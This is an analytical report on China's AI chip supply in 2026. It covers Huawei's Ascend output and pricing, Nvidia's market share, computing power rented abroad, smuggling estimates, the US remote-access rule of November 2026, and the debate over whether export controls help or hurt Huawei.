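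The table shows how much computing power Tencent could have bought if it had spent half of its 81.4 billion yuan on a single kind of AI chip. The one-half share is a guess. The Ascend prices are from September 2026, and the H200 price is one-eighth of the price of a server on China's unofficial market.

| Chip | Price (yuan) | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 80,000 | 510,000 | 260,000 |
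| Ascend 950DT | 250,000 | 160,000 | 83,000 |
| H200, unofficial market | 750,000 | 54,000 | 54,000 |

The same money could therefore buy nearly five times as much peak computing power in one case as in another. Huawei also could not supply the cheapest option in one quarter, since 510,000 chips would be two-thirds of the 950PRs it aimed to make in the year. Spending can also be high because prices are high. Lau said that equipment prices would stay high in 2027 before falling substantially in 2028.

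Timing also makes the totals hard to interpret. Tencent reported 81.4 billion yuan of capital spending but paid out only 65.1 billion, and it has been paying suppliers in advance under long-term contracts. Some of this year's payments may therefore be for computing power that arrives in 2027.

Some payments for computing power also seem to fall outside capital spending. Tencent's operating profit of 68.1 billion yuan in the quarter was roughly enough to cover its capital payments, but its free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and investments, was minus 69 billion yuan. City News Service attributes the negative cash flow to prepayments for computing power. The gap between profit and cash flow suggests that Tencent paid tens of billions of yuan beyond its capital payments, possibly including rent for computers that other companies own.

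### Why estimates of Nvidia's share since 2025 range from zero to 55%

Estimates of market share differ because they cover different periods and products, and because some count chips while others may count revenue.

| Source | Period | Nvidia | Huawei | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | Before the controls | About 95% | – | Executive's statement |
| Bernstein | 2025 | About 40% | About 40% | Broker's estimate |
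| Tom's Hardware | 2025 | 55% | About 20% | Shipments |
| Bernstein | 2026 | 8% | 50% | Broker's forecast |
| Huang | Spring 2026 | 0% | – | Executive's statement |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | 34% | 28% | Shipments |
| Xu | Autumn 2026 | Lower than Huawei's | Higher than Nvidia's | Huawei's own data, without figures |

Huawei's 20% share for 2025 is calculated from its 812,000 chips, about half of all Chinese-made shipments. Bernstein's estimate is twice as high. The difference may arise because Bernstein measured revenue and many of the units in the shipment count were cheap cards, or because Bernstein used a narrower definition of an AI chip. The press accounts of its figures don't explain the difference.

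Huang told a podcast in spring 2026 that Nvidia had "dropped to zero" in China, which was already an exaggeration if he meant every kind of Nvidia chip. Nvidia's annual filing said that it was "effectively foreclosed" from competing in China's data-centre computing market. The filing is stronger evidence than the podcast because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors, but it concerns a narrower market than IDC seems to count. Even in that market, zero was outdated by October, when Nvidia recorded $2.4 billion in quarterly sales.

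IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Almost no H200s had arrived by then, and H20 sales had been weak, so the total probably includes less powerful cards that needed no licence, and may include old stock. IDC did not specify the products or say whether it counted smuggled chips. If it counted them, its total could be higher than Nvidia's own figure for sales to China even if both were accurate.

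IDC's 34% for Nvidia is also far above the 8% Bernstein forecast for the year. The forecast could still be roughly right by Bernstein's definition, but IDC's count makes it unsafe to say that Nvidia's chips have nearly disappeared from the Chinese market.

Eric Xu's claim that Ascend now outsells Nvidia is plausible but unproven. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei said data on Nvidia's share were hard to collect and it was relying on what it had received. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* points out that Xu gave no sales figures. In IDC's data, Nvidia was still ahead by about 106,000 units in the first half of the year. But Huawei's shipments had grown by up to 90% in a year while Nvidia's had nearly halved, so Huawei could have moved ahead by September.

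Unit counts and revenue don't show which company added more computing power. At Epoch AI's average of 0.59 H100-equivalents per Ascend, Huawei's 572,000 chips equal about 340,000 H100s. Nvidia's 678,000 chips would equal only about 100,000 H100s if they all had the H20's arithmetic speed, but nearly 1.6 million if they were all smuggled B200s. Neither extreme is realistic, but even a modest share of smuggled Blackwells would put Nvidia ahead of Huawei.

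## Computing power rented abroad and chips smuggled into China

Sales figures for China leave out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, mostly in South-east Asia, and the banned chips that smugglers bring into China. Most published estimates put the rented chips at close to 1 million H100-equivalents or more, which is more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

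### Why Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy

US export rules control the movement of goods, software and technology. A Chinese company that rents computing power sends its data to a data centre abroad, such as one in Malaysia, and receives the results, while the chips stay there. The US Commerce Department had advised that this service fell outside the rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, as the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. In May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, therefore described the rentals as neither clandestine nor illicit.

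The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted the practice, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule.

The largest leases may have been less clearly legal. The department now says that suppliers already needed a licence to export chips on behalf of a Chinese company, including one that would remotely use more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the government's claims about past deployments contestable.

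### Who rented, and how much

Alibaba and ByteDance moved some training of their latest models to Singapore, Malaysia and other countries after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025 (Jacobs, *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, summarising Financial Times reporting). DeepSeek was an exception because it had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips inside China.

Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, equivalent to about 34,000 H100s. That is $80,000 per chip, about twice what a B300 costs to buy, but the rent also covers the building, electricity and networking. Tencent reportedly had a five-year lease on another 100,000 chips from the American company Oracle. Oracle cancelled it in early November 2026 after US officials raised concerns, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis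 in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

ByteDance is probably the largest data-centre tenant in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. DayOne, which runs the two biggest sites there, earns 69% of its revenue from an unnamed technology company with a short-video platform, and ChinaTalk infers that this is ByteDance. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them.

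The table compares estimates of the total. The two forecasts are from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, as reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The April row combines the estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* with the share that ChinaTalk later gave for it. Figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from the others in the row.

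| Estimate | Rented abroad (million H100-equivalents) | All Chinese computing power (million) | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | More than 0.9* | 2.8 | More than a third |
| IFP, for 2026 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 22%* |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 | About 6* | About a fifth |
| IFP, for the end of 2027, before the new US rule | 2.8 | 8.8 | 32%* |

The estimates of rented power for 2026 vary less than the estimates of China's total, but ChinaTalk's April figure was probably too high. Sites with likely Chinese tenants in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam added about 0.7 million H100-equivalents between January and October. If the rented total was 1.2 million in November, it would have been only about 0.5 million in January.

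*Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), another account of IFP's work, gives a similar share, 23%, but puts China's total at only 1.7 million by the end of 2026, which would mean about 0.4 million rented. It doesn't explain why its total is so much lower.

Rented chips matter more for training than their share of the total suggests, because they tend to be in larger clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide a third of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models. It also cites Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, who found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs. Those labs must have rented the chips or obtained smuggled ones.

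### Smuggled chips: what is alleged and what is established

No government has published a total for smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects the public cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90% of that, and neither had led to a finding of guilt.

| Case | Legal status | Amount | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
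| Employees of the server maker Supermicro | Indictment | $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips allegedly diverted | About 141,000 |
| Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company | Criminal investigation | About 50,000 chips reportedly missing from its data centres | About 111,000 |
| Hao Global | Plea agreement | 1,776 chips believed to have reached China | 1,776 |

Even if the Supermicro allegations are true, some of the chips may not have reached China. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers there, although prosecutors appear to believe that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth arrived.

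The Megaspeed figure is weaker evidence. It is the difference between the roughly 136,000 chips Megaspeed reportedly imported and the 86,000 Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites. Dhar's *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* reports that the US Justice and Commerce Departments confirmed in November 2026 that they were investigating the company for possible smuggling. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing chips went to China.

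Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all the computing power in China at the time. It combines two calculations:

- **From known cases.** Epoch AI discounts the alleged amounts for claims that may be false and then allows for undetected smuggling. This gives a median of about 530,000.
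- **From the market inside China.** Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of sellers by the likely number of chips each one sold, then adds chips that bypassed them. This gives about 700,000.

The first result depends mostly on how much smuggling goes undetected. If the known cases brought 100,000 H100-equivalents into China, the total would be 400,000 if those cases were a quarter of all smuggling, and 1 million if they were 10%. Epoch AI uses a quarter as its central assumption, partly by analogy with the detection of tax evasion.

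ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the same period. The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. They roughly agree, but this is weak confirmation because both drew on the same 2024 study by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also changed his account of chip smuggling. He had said there was "no evidence" of it, according to Miller in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*. On 3 December 2026, Huang told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips inside, *Chip-Exportkontrollen* reports. He gave no quantity in the published remarks.

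### The rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department's new rule took effect on 19 November. The department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre outside the United States that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule therefore treats a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company as Chinese.

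To convert the threshold into chips, divide it by the TPP of one chip. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800, or about 759 chips. Commentators usually round this to 750 or 760. Newer chips reach the limit in much smaller numbers:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
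| Rubin | 140,000 | 86 |

One standard rack of 72 Rubin chips is below the limit, but two racks exceed it. The chips Tencent leases in Japan total 540 million TPP (15,000 chips × 36,000 TPP each), about 45 times the limit.

Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across several data centres run as one system, because the rule counts those data centres together. *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, points out that it is less clear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of them combined. If it applies to the combined total, several small customers could push a data centre over the limit.

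The rule also covers chips that are already installed. An operator that starts renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies needs permission even if it bought the chips for another purpose. Operators that were already doing so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. AnJie Broad stresses that they must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it.

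Suppliers also need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the quantity or purpose. The department considers these countries a higher risk for diversion. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports, but they are still subject to the separate limit on renting to Chinese companies. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also requires a licence for the United Arab Emirates, except for preapproved entities.

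**Recommender systems.** Operators don't need a licence under the rental limit if the customer uses the computing power only to rank, filter or suggest products and content, and the arrangement has been reported to the department. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. The exemption could be important for ByteDance, whose video apps depend on recommendations. Outsiders can't easily check whether a large cluster is used only for recommendations, and McGuire told ChinaTalk that a broad interpretation could create a very large loophole.

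The rule's effect depends on how many licences the department grants and how strictly it checks. It will review applications case by case and has published no criteria for data centres that serve Chinese companies. WilmerHale questions whether the department has the legal authority to regulate remote access, since Congress has not passed a bill that would have provided it.

ChinaTalk modelled how much the rule would delay the growth of China's computing power for advanced training. The delay by the end of 2028 would be a little over a month for every tenth of its rented computing power that China loses, so losing half would set it back by about half a year.

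### First effects on models and budgets

Tencent executives told analysts that the company can run inference on Chinese chips, but it expects the rule to delay its next model. Lau also expected the restrictions to speed up Chinese chip development, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*.

Two smaller developers, Zhipu (Z.ai) and Moonshot, may be more exposed. Zhipu expected to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but it is behind schedule, and one source told Reuters the rule could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin also cites a person familiar with Moonshot, who said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. That would happen only if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing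 power.

The rule is unlikely to explain all of Zhipu's delay. Reuters reported the delay just a week after the rule took effect, when existing providers still had almost three months to get licences. Some providers may have cut off Chinese customers early, as Oracle did. American AI companies have also been trying to stop Chinese developers from training on their models' outputs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Lin that those efforts would mainly affect smaller updates, while the loss of rented computing power would affect the large training runs behind flagship models.

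The larger companies are changing their budgets. Reuters reported on 2 December that Tencent might move as much as half of its 2027 budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers. The report relies on four unnamed people, one of whom said Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips that year (Straits Times, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*).

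Half of that sum would buy much less computing power from Huawei. For 15 billion yuan, an overseas data-centre company could buy about 56,000 B300s at $40,000 each, equivalent to 140,000 H100s. At September's prices, Tencent could buy either of these:

- about 190,000 Ascend 950PRs, equivalent to 96,000 H100s
- 60,000 Ascend 950DTs, the version better suited to training, equivalent to 31,000 H100s

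Given the long wait for Ascends, Huawei may not be able to deliver that many soon.

Alibaba and ByteDance are also moving money to Chinese chips. Alibaba plans to spend more on T-Head, and ByteDance plans to spend more on its own designs and on chips from Huawei and Cambricon. None of the three companies has decided how much to move, because they don't yet know how strictly Washington will enforce the rule. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made abroad, so T-Head and ByteDance may struggle to get more chips made even with larger budgets.

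Some of the money may go unspent. Three of Reuters' sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and one expects Tencent's overall spending to fall in 2027. Alibaba's Wu said in November that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity.

### What the demand shows about Nvidia's lead

Chinese companies have gone to great lengths to use Nvidia chips. They have trained models in other countries and signed leases that often last five to seven years. Buyers of smuggled chips have paid up to twice the normal price. This suggests that Nvidia's chips are worth more to them than the Chinese chips they can get, especially for training. The preference is long-standing. Epoch AI found that developers had used Western hardware to train more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024.

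Asking prices give a rough idea of the premium for Nvidia's chips over Huawei's. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking about 750,000 yuan for each H200, three times what Huawei was quoting for an Ascend 950DT in September. The H200 has about twice the peak arithmetic speed and 1.2 times the memory bandwidth, so it cost about 50% more per unit of arithmetic and 2.5 times as much per unit of bandwidth.

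Part of that premium is for getting a chip sooner, because a company that needs computing power now may pay extra for whatever is available. If Huawei made ten times as many Ascends, demand for Nvidia's chips could fall even if the Ascends were no faster. The demand therefore reflects Nvidia's larger total output as well as its better chips.

Some of the demand has little to do with the hardware. Companies with years of CUDA code save work by staying with Nvidia, and those with customers in South-east Asia have reason to run their models nearby. Beijing has also told companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their overseas operations. Long leases reflect the chips available when companies signed them, so they are weak evidence of how good the newest Ascends are.

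A company that could get enough of both Nvidia and Chinese chips and still chose Nvidia would be better evidence. DeepSeek's return to Nvidia after its failed R2 run comes close, but that run predated the Ascend 950.

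## Whether export controls lengthen or shorten the lead

US export controls can help Huawei as well as hurt it, because Chinese companies that are barred from buying or renting Nvidia chips spend some of that money with Huawei instead.

The controls restrict Huawei's supply of memory and its manufacturers' supply of tools. Huawei therefore makes fewer and slower chips than it otherwise could, so Nvidia's lead grows.

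Export controls help Huawei by protecting demand for its chips. Companies that would prefer Nvidia's chips buy Huawei's Ascend chips instead, and their money pays for Huawei's next design. Its factories get more practice, and demanding customers find faults that Huawei can fix. Later chips become cheaper and better, so Nvidia's lead shrinks.

These effects come mostly from different rules, which Washington could combine in four ways:

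| | China can buy Nvidia's best chips | China cannot buy Nvidia's best chips |
|---|---|---|
| **China can buy advanced tools and memory** | Huawei has good supplies but faces competition | Huawei has good supplies and a protected market |
| **China cannot buy advanced tools and memory** | Huawei has poor supplies and faces competition | Huawei has poor supplies and a protected market |

Current policy is close to the bottom right. The bottom left might work better if the only aim were to keep Nvidia ahead of Huawei, but it would give Chinese AI developers far more computing power, which the controls were supposed to prevent. The dispute is therefore partly about what the controls are for.

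Beijing can also protect Huawei's market whatever Washington does, as its resistance to the H200 showed.

### How practice lowers costs

Economists often describe learning from production with a curve on which the cost of each unit falls by a fixed share every time cumulative output doubles:

cost now = starting cost × (1 − *L*)^*d*

Here *L* is the learning rate and *d* is the number of times cumulative output has doubled. At a 20% learning rate, a chip that cost $10,000 after the first million units would cost $8,000 after two million and $6,400 after four million. In chipmaking, much of the saving comes from higher yields.

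A learning rate of 20 per cent is realistic for memory chips. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) found that average across several generations of DRAM.

Huawei made about 0.9 million Ascend chips in late 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Suppose it makes 1.5 million in 2026 with a protected market, but would make only half as many if its customers could buy freely from Nvidia.

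| | Protected market | Open market |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative output at the end of 2026 | 2.4 million | 1.65 million |
| Doublings since the end of 2025 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Unit cost compared with the end of 2025 | 73% | 82% |

Protection would make Huawei's chips about 11% cheaper to produce after a year. That is a modest gain, since Nvidia's B300 offers about six times as much arithmetic per dollar as the Ascend 950DT.

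The true gain may be smaller. *Industrial policy in the global semiconductor sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) finds in preliminary estimates that chipmakers learn less from their own production than economists commonly believe. With a learning rate of 10%, the advantage in the example falls to between 5% and 6%. Irwin and Klenow also found that experience with one generation of memory chips usually helped little with the next. If the same is true of logic chips, SMIC's years of practice on N+2 will help it less with N+3.

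The example also assumes that protection increases Huawei's output. If a memory shortage limits Huawei to 1.5 million chips, and it could have sold that many even while competing with Nvidia, protection gives its factories no extra practice.

### Whether Huawei's output rises with demand

Rising prices suggest that supply has been a tighter limit than demand in 2026. In the spring, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered hundreds of thousands of Ascend 950PRs to prepare for DeepSeek's V4 model. The chip's price rose 20% within weeks, according to five people who spoke to The Information. By September, both the 950PR and the older 910C cost about 20,000 yuan more than at the start of the year, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026).

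Reuters attributes the price increases mainly to the cost of high-bandwidth memory. That explanation fits the 950DT better than the 950PR, which probably contains no such memory, or the 910C, which uses mostly stockpiled memory. Strong demand and limited supply probably explain much of the rise in the other two chips' prices, although ordinary memory has become more expensive too.

Buyers have also had trouble getting chips at any price, so additional orders mostly lengthen the queue. Liang (2026) reports in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that none were left by late August. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a single data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. That is half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. A Reuters source said that Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Chinese designer, had given ByteDance chips it had set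 aside for its own use.

Huawei's revenue growth is the best evidence that export controls shorten the lead. The company expects AI chip revenue to grow by 60% in 2026, while Epoch AI's estimates imply that the number of chips will grow by almost 90%. Revenue is therefore growing because Huawei is selling more chips, and the average chip brings in less than it did in 2025 because the cheaper 950PR makes up half of the total. Output has risen with demand, but largely because Huawei designed a chip that avoids the scarcest component.

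Revenue and secure orders can also pay for new factories. Huawei is adding two plants of its own, according to Tom's Hardware, and SMIC wants to increase its output at 7 and 5 nanometres fivefold to 100,000 wafers a month within two years, and then to 500,000 by 2030. The 2030 target is almost six times the 85,000 wafers a month that CSIS thinks SMIC's existing ASML lithography machines can support, so SMIC would need many more machines, from abroad or from Chinese suppliers that have only just begun production. More logic dies would also be of limited use without more memory.

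Huawei's decision to bring the Ascend 960DT forward by nine months is weaker evidence that export controls shorten Nvidia's lead. Huawei can finish a design sooner by adding money and engineers, but it has not explained how it will make the chip in volume.

Huawei can still benefit from protected demand while its output is fixed. Charging an extra 20,000 yuan for each of the 750,000 950PRs planned for 2026 would bring in 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion), though suppliers would take some of it. The controls also push developers like DeepSeek towards Ascend. Even if Huawei can sell every chip anyway, it learns more from selling to DeepSeek than to a government office with simple needs. This probably helps Huawei's software more than its manufacturing.

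### The case that the controls backfired

Huang said at the Computex trade show in May 2025 that export controls gave Chinese companies "the spirit and energy and government support" to develop faster (TRT World, *US export controls on AI chips to China are 'a failure'*). *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) argues that because data centres and software take years to plan, companies avoid depending on chips that a new regulation could take away. This gives even companies that prefer Nvidia a reason to invest in a Chinese alternative. Castro points out that Chinese agencies and industry associations have opposed a return to American suppliers even when Washington eased its rules.

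This argument is persuasive about customers. It also suggests that lifting the controls now would not undo their effect, because Washington might restore them. But it doesn't show that Huawei's chips are improving faster than they would have with better tools and memory. Castro, who heads a think tank with some corporate funding, accepts that the controls have delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to use weaker technology.

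The controls could also shorten Nvidia's lead by reducing the money it has for research. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), a report from Castro's think tank, estimates that American companies would lose about $77 billion in chip sales in the first year after a complete break with China. That scenario covers the whole semiconductor industry and goes far beyond current policy. Nvidia alone took in $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, so lost Chinese sales are probably not holding back its designs. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 American and allied chip companies and found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed innovation.

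Just before the October 2022 export controls, Rakesh Kumar, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, predicted that they would fail. In the interview *'I told you so'* (Gordon, 2026), he says that most uses of AI, such as robots and smart cameras, don't need the most advanced chips. He argues that cutting China off pushed it to build an industry that can now supply chips for those uses by itself. For military and strategic uses that do need the best models, Kumar thinks China can compensate with better algorithms, open-source software and advanced packaging, at a higher cost.

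If the goal was to keep useful AI out of China, Kumar is right that the controls failed. He is less convincing on whether Chinese chips are catching up. He says Chinese models are now very close to American ones, but developers trained many of the Chinese models on Nvidia chips, including rented and probably smuggled ones. Gordon also mentions that Huawei has shipped more than 100 million devices with its own Kirin processors since 2023, but phone chips are much easier to make than AI chips.

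Kumar also accuses American officials of changing their definition of success, because they now talk less about stopping Chinese AI and more about keeping the United States at the frontier. The criticism is fair, but the controls could still be achieving the second goal after failing at the first.

Ganglani reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, thinks the November 2026 rule delays Chinese AI developers now but will speed up the domestic chip industry in the long run, because every Chinese company will have to rely on domestic chips. Alibaba's Eddie Wu said on an earnings call that the company's work on domestic computing power was already ahead of expectations.

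Lau's predictions of harm and of faster development can both be right if the harm comes first. Tencent's next model is already late, and any extra money Tencent gives Huawei in 2027 will go to a supplier that is already sold out. Faster development would have to wait for new factories and more memory. Lau didn't say when he expects it, so his remarks are little help in judging whether Huawei will be closer to Nvidia in 2030.

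### The case that the controls work

McGuire's best evidence is Huawei's history. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he points out that in 2019 Huawei designed an AI chip that was, on paper, the world's most powerful, ahead of Nvidia's V100, and had TSMC make it. Washington then cut Huawei off from TSMC. When Huawei launched the Ascend 950, it was four to six years behind Nvidia in raw computing power. Since Huawei could already design a leading chip, losing TSMC is the most likely reason for much of the gap. Nvidia's pace also contributed, and the 2019 comparison leaves out software, where Huawei was probably already behind.

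*In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) adds that ASML has shipped no EUV machines to China since the Dutch restrictions began in 2019. It attributes Huawei's growing output to older DUV machines, which ASML can still sell to most Chinese buyers. On this view, Huawei is advancing because the controls have gaps, and tighter controls would slow it.

Charles Wessner of CSIS argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) that export controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. He says the United States should combine narrow restrictions with steady investment in its own technology.

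### Three million H200s

McGuire also calculated that if Washington relaxed the controls and Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

The table converts McGuire's figures into H100-equivalents. He used a forecast of Huawei's output that he considered very high, to avoid exaggerating the effect of the sales.

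| Source of chips | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Imports in 2026 | 3 million H200s | 3.0 million |
| Huawei in 2026 | 1 million Ascend 910Cs and 1 million Ascend 950s | 1.3 million |
| Huawei in 2027 | 4 million Ascend 950s | 2.0 million |

The imports contain more computing power than Huawei is forecast to produce in either 2026 or 2027. Huawei could match them in 2028 if it made three million Ascend 960s, each about as fast as an H100. McGuire's result therefore follows from his assumptions, but he compares the imports with one year of production at a time. Huawei's forecast output for 2026 and 2027 totals 3.3 million H100-equivalents, so its combined output would match the imports by late 2027. Under McGuire's middle forecast, which is half as high, that would take until 2028.

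Three million was also far more than Washington later allowed. The think tank CNAS (2026) estimated that the January 2026 rule permitted the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, or 2.3 million if the administration approved every eligible type of chip. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) put the limit at up to one million chips. Only several tens of thousands seem to have reached mainland China.

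McGuire calculated how much the sales would help Chinese AI developers. If four large companies split the three million chips equally and each put its share in a single data centre, each data centre would be about three times as powerful as the largest in the world at the time.

As long as Huawei sells every chip it makes, a modest number of H200s would add to China's computing power without taking many of Huawei's customers. Three million H200s might be enough to end the shortage, lower the price of Huawei's Ascend chips and give developers less reason to work on its software. A sale that large could therefore help Chinese AI and also lengthen Nvidia's lead over Huawei, so McGuire and Huang could both be partly right.

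### What would have happened without controls

Measuring the effect of the controls would require comparing China's chip industry today with what it would have been without them. Nobody can observe that alternative, and no other country is similar enough to China to stand in for it.

Huawei's AI chip revenue would probably have grown even without export controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 controls, and demand for AI chips then rose around the world.

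China was also funding its own chip industry long before 2022. Defence24's *Why have US chip export controls failed?* lists state investment funds of $22 billion in 2014, $29 billion in 2019 and $47.5 billion in 2024. The 2014 fund shows that Beijing already wanted to rely less on foreign chips. The larger, later funds may be a response to American pressure or the next stages of the same plan.

Huawei's Eric Xu has thanked the United States for its pressure and said that Huawei would not otherwise have developed its new approach to chip design, according to *Higher walls, stronger innovation* in the Global Times, a Chinese state-owned newspaper. Xu should know why Huawei changed course, but both Huawei and the newspaper benefit if Americans believe that export controls are futile.

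The export controls were incomplete. TSMC made millions of dies for Huawei, and Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips abroad. McGuire says in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that Washington had not been enforcing a rule meant to stop Chinese designers from having TSMC make their AI chips. Huawei built its record up to 2026 under these incomplete controls, so full enforcement might have had a different result.

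One partial substitute for the missing comparison is a forecast from before Washington tightened the rules. In September 2023 Patel, Ahmad and Xie argued in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that the sanctions had already failed, and predicted what would follow if nothing changed:

| Forecast in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A Huawei chip on a "true 5nm" process in 2025 or 2026; they thought more than 130 million transistors per mm² was possible | SMIC's N+3 process arrived in 2025 with 113 million |
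| 30,000 wafers a month could supply more than 10 million H100-sized dies a year | SMIC may have twice that capacity in 2026, but Huawei will make about 1.5 million chips |

The forecast was fairly good on SMIC's technology but much too high on the potential for AI chips. It noted that no rule at the time limited high-bandwidth memory. Washington restricted that memory in December 2024, and it then became Huawei's main bottleneck, which suggests that the later controls made a real difference. But the forecast also assumed that half of the large dies would work, which is better than any published estimate of SMIC's yield on Ascend dies in 2025, so some of the error would have occurred without new rules.

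*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patenting in technologies that the controls affect with patenting in those they don't. In the restricted fields, American applications in China fell by 12% to 40% relative to other fields, while applications by Chinese and other foreign inventors in China did not fall significantly. Chinese companies also filed fewer patents abroad. The controls seem to have reduced the flow of American knowledge into China without an obvious drop in Chinese invention at home. However, patent counts are a crude measure and don't show whether Huawei could make better chips.

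### Earlier cases of catching up

China and its neighbours have caught up in other industries, which is a large part of why people expect Huawei to do the same.

The South Korean and Taiwanese governments supported their chipmakers, but those chipmakers also learned a great deal from foreign companies. Samsung entered the memory business in 1983 with a design licensed from Micron, and the Dutch company Philips gave TSMC technology and capital when it started in 1987. Goldberg (2024) argues that government support succeeded in South Korea and Taiwan because of this kind of exchange, and that support alone had not been enough in China. Her study with Juhász and others finds that chipmakers learn from the designers and suppliers they work with, and that those companies can choose to exclude a country, which export controls force them to do.

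*Innovation and international technology transfer* (De la Tour, Glachant and Ménière, 2011) describes how Chinese solar panel manufacturers bought their production equipment on a competitive world market and hired experienced managers from the Chinese diaspora. They exported more than 95% of what they made, so a protected home market had little to do with their early growth.

Chinese factories could buy most of the tools they needed to make older, less advanced chips. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that China's capacity grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025, and now makes up about half of the world total. Chinese buyers have also been switching to domestic suppliers, partly as a hedge against future controls. This is the closest precedent for protected demand helping Chinese suppliers, and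 it comes from a part of the industry where factories could expand.

| Condition | South Korea and Taiwan | Solar panels | Older chips in China | Chinese AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government support | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access to the best tools for the job | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Help from foreign companies | Extensive | Through equipment and managers | Through equipment | Now very limited |
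| Main early customers | Abroad | Abroad | Largely at home | At home |

China's AI chip industry has the money, and it has more eager customers at home than the solar industry had, but it lacks the access to foreign tools and knowledge that all the other cases had.

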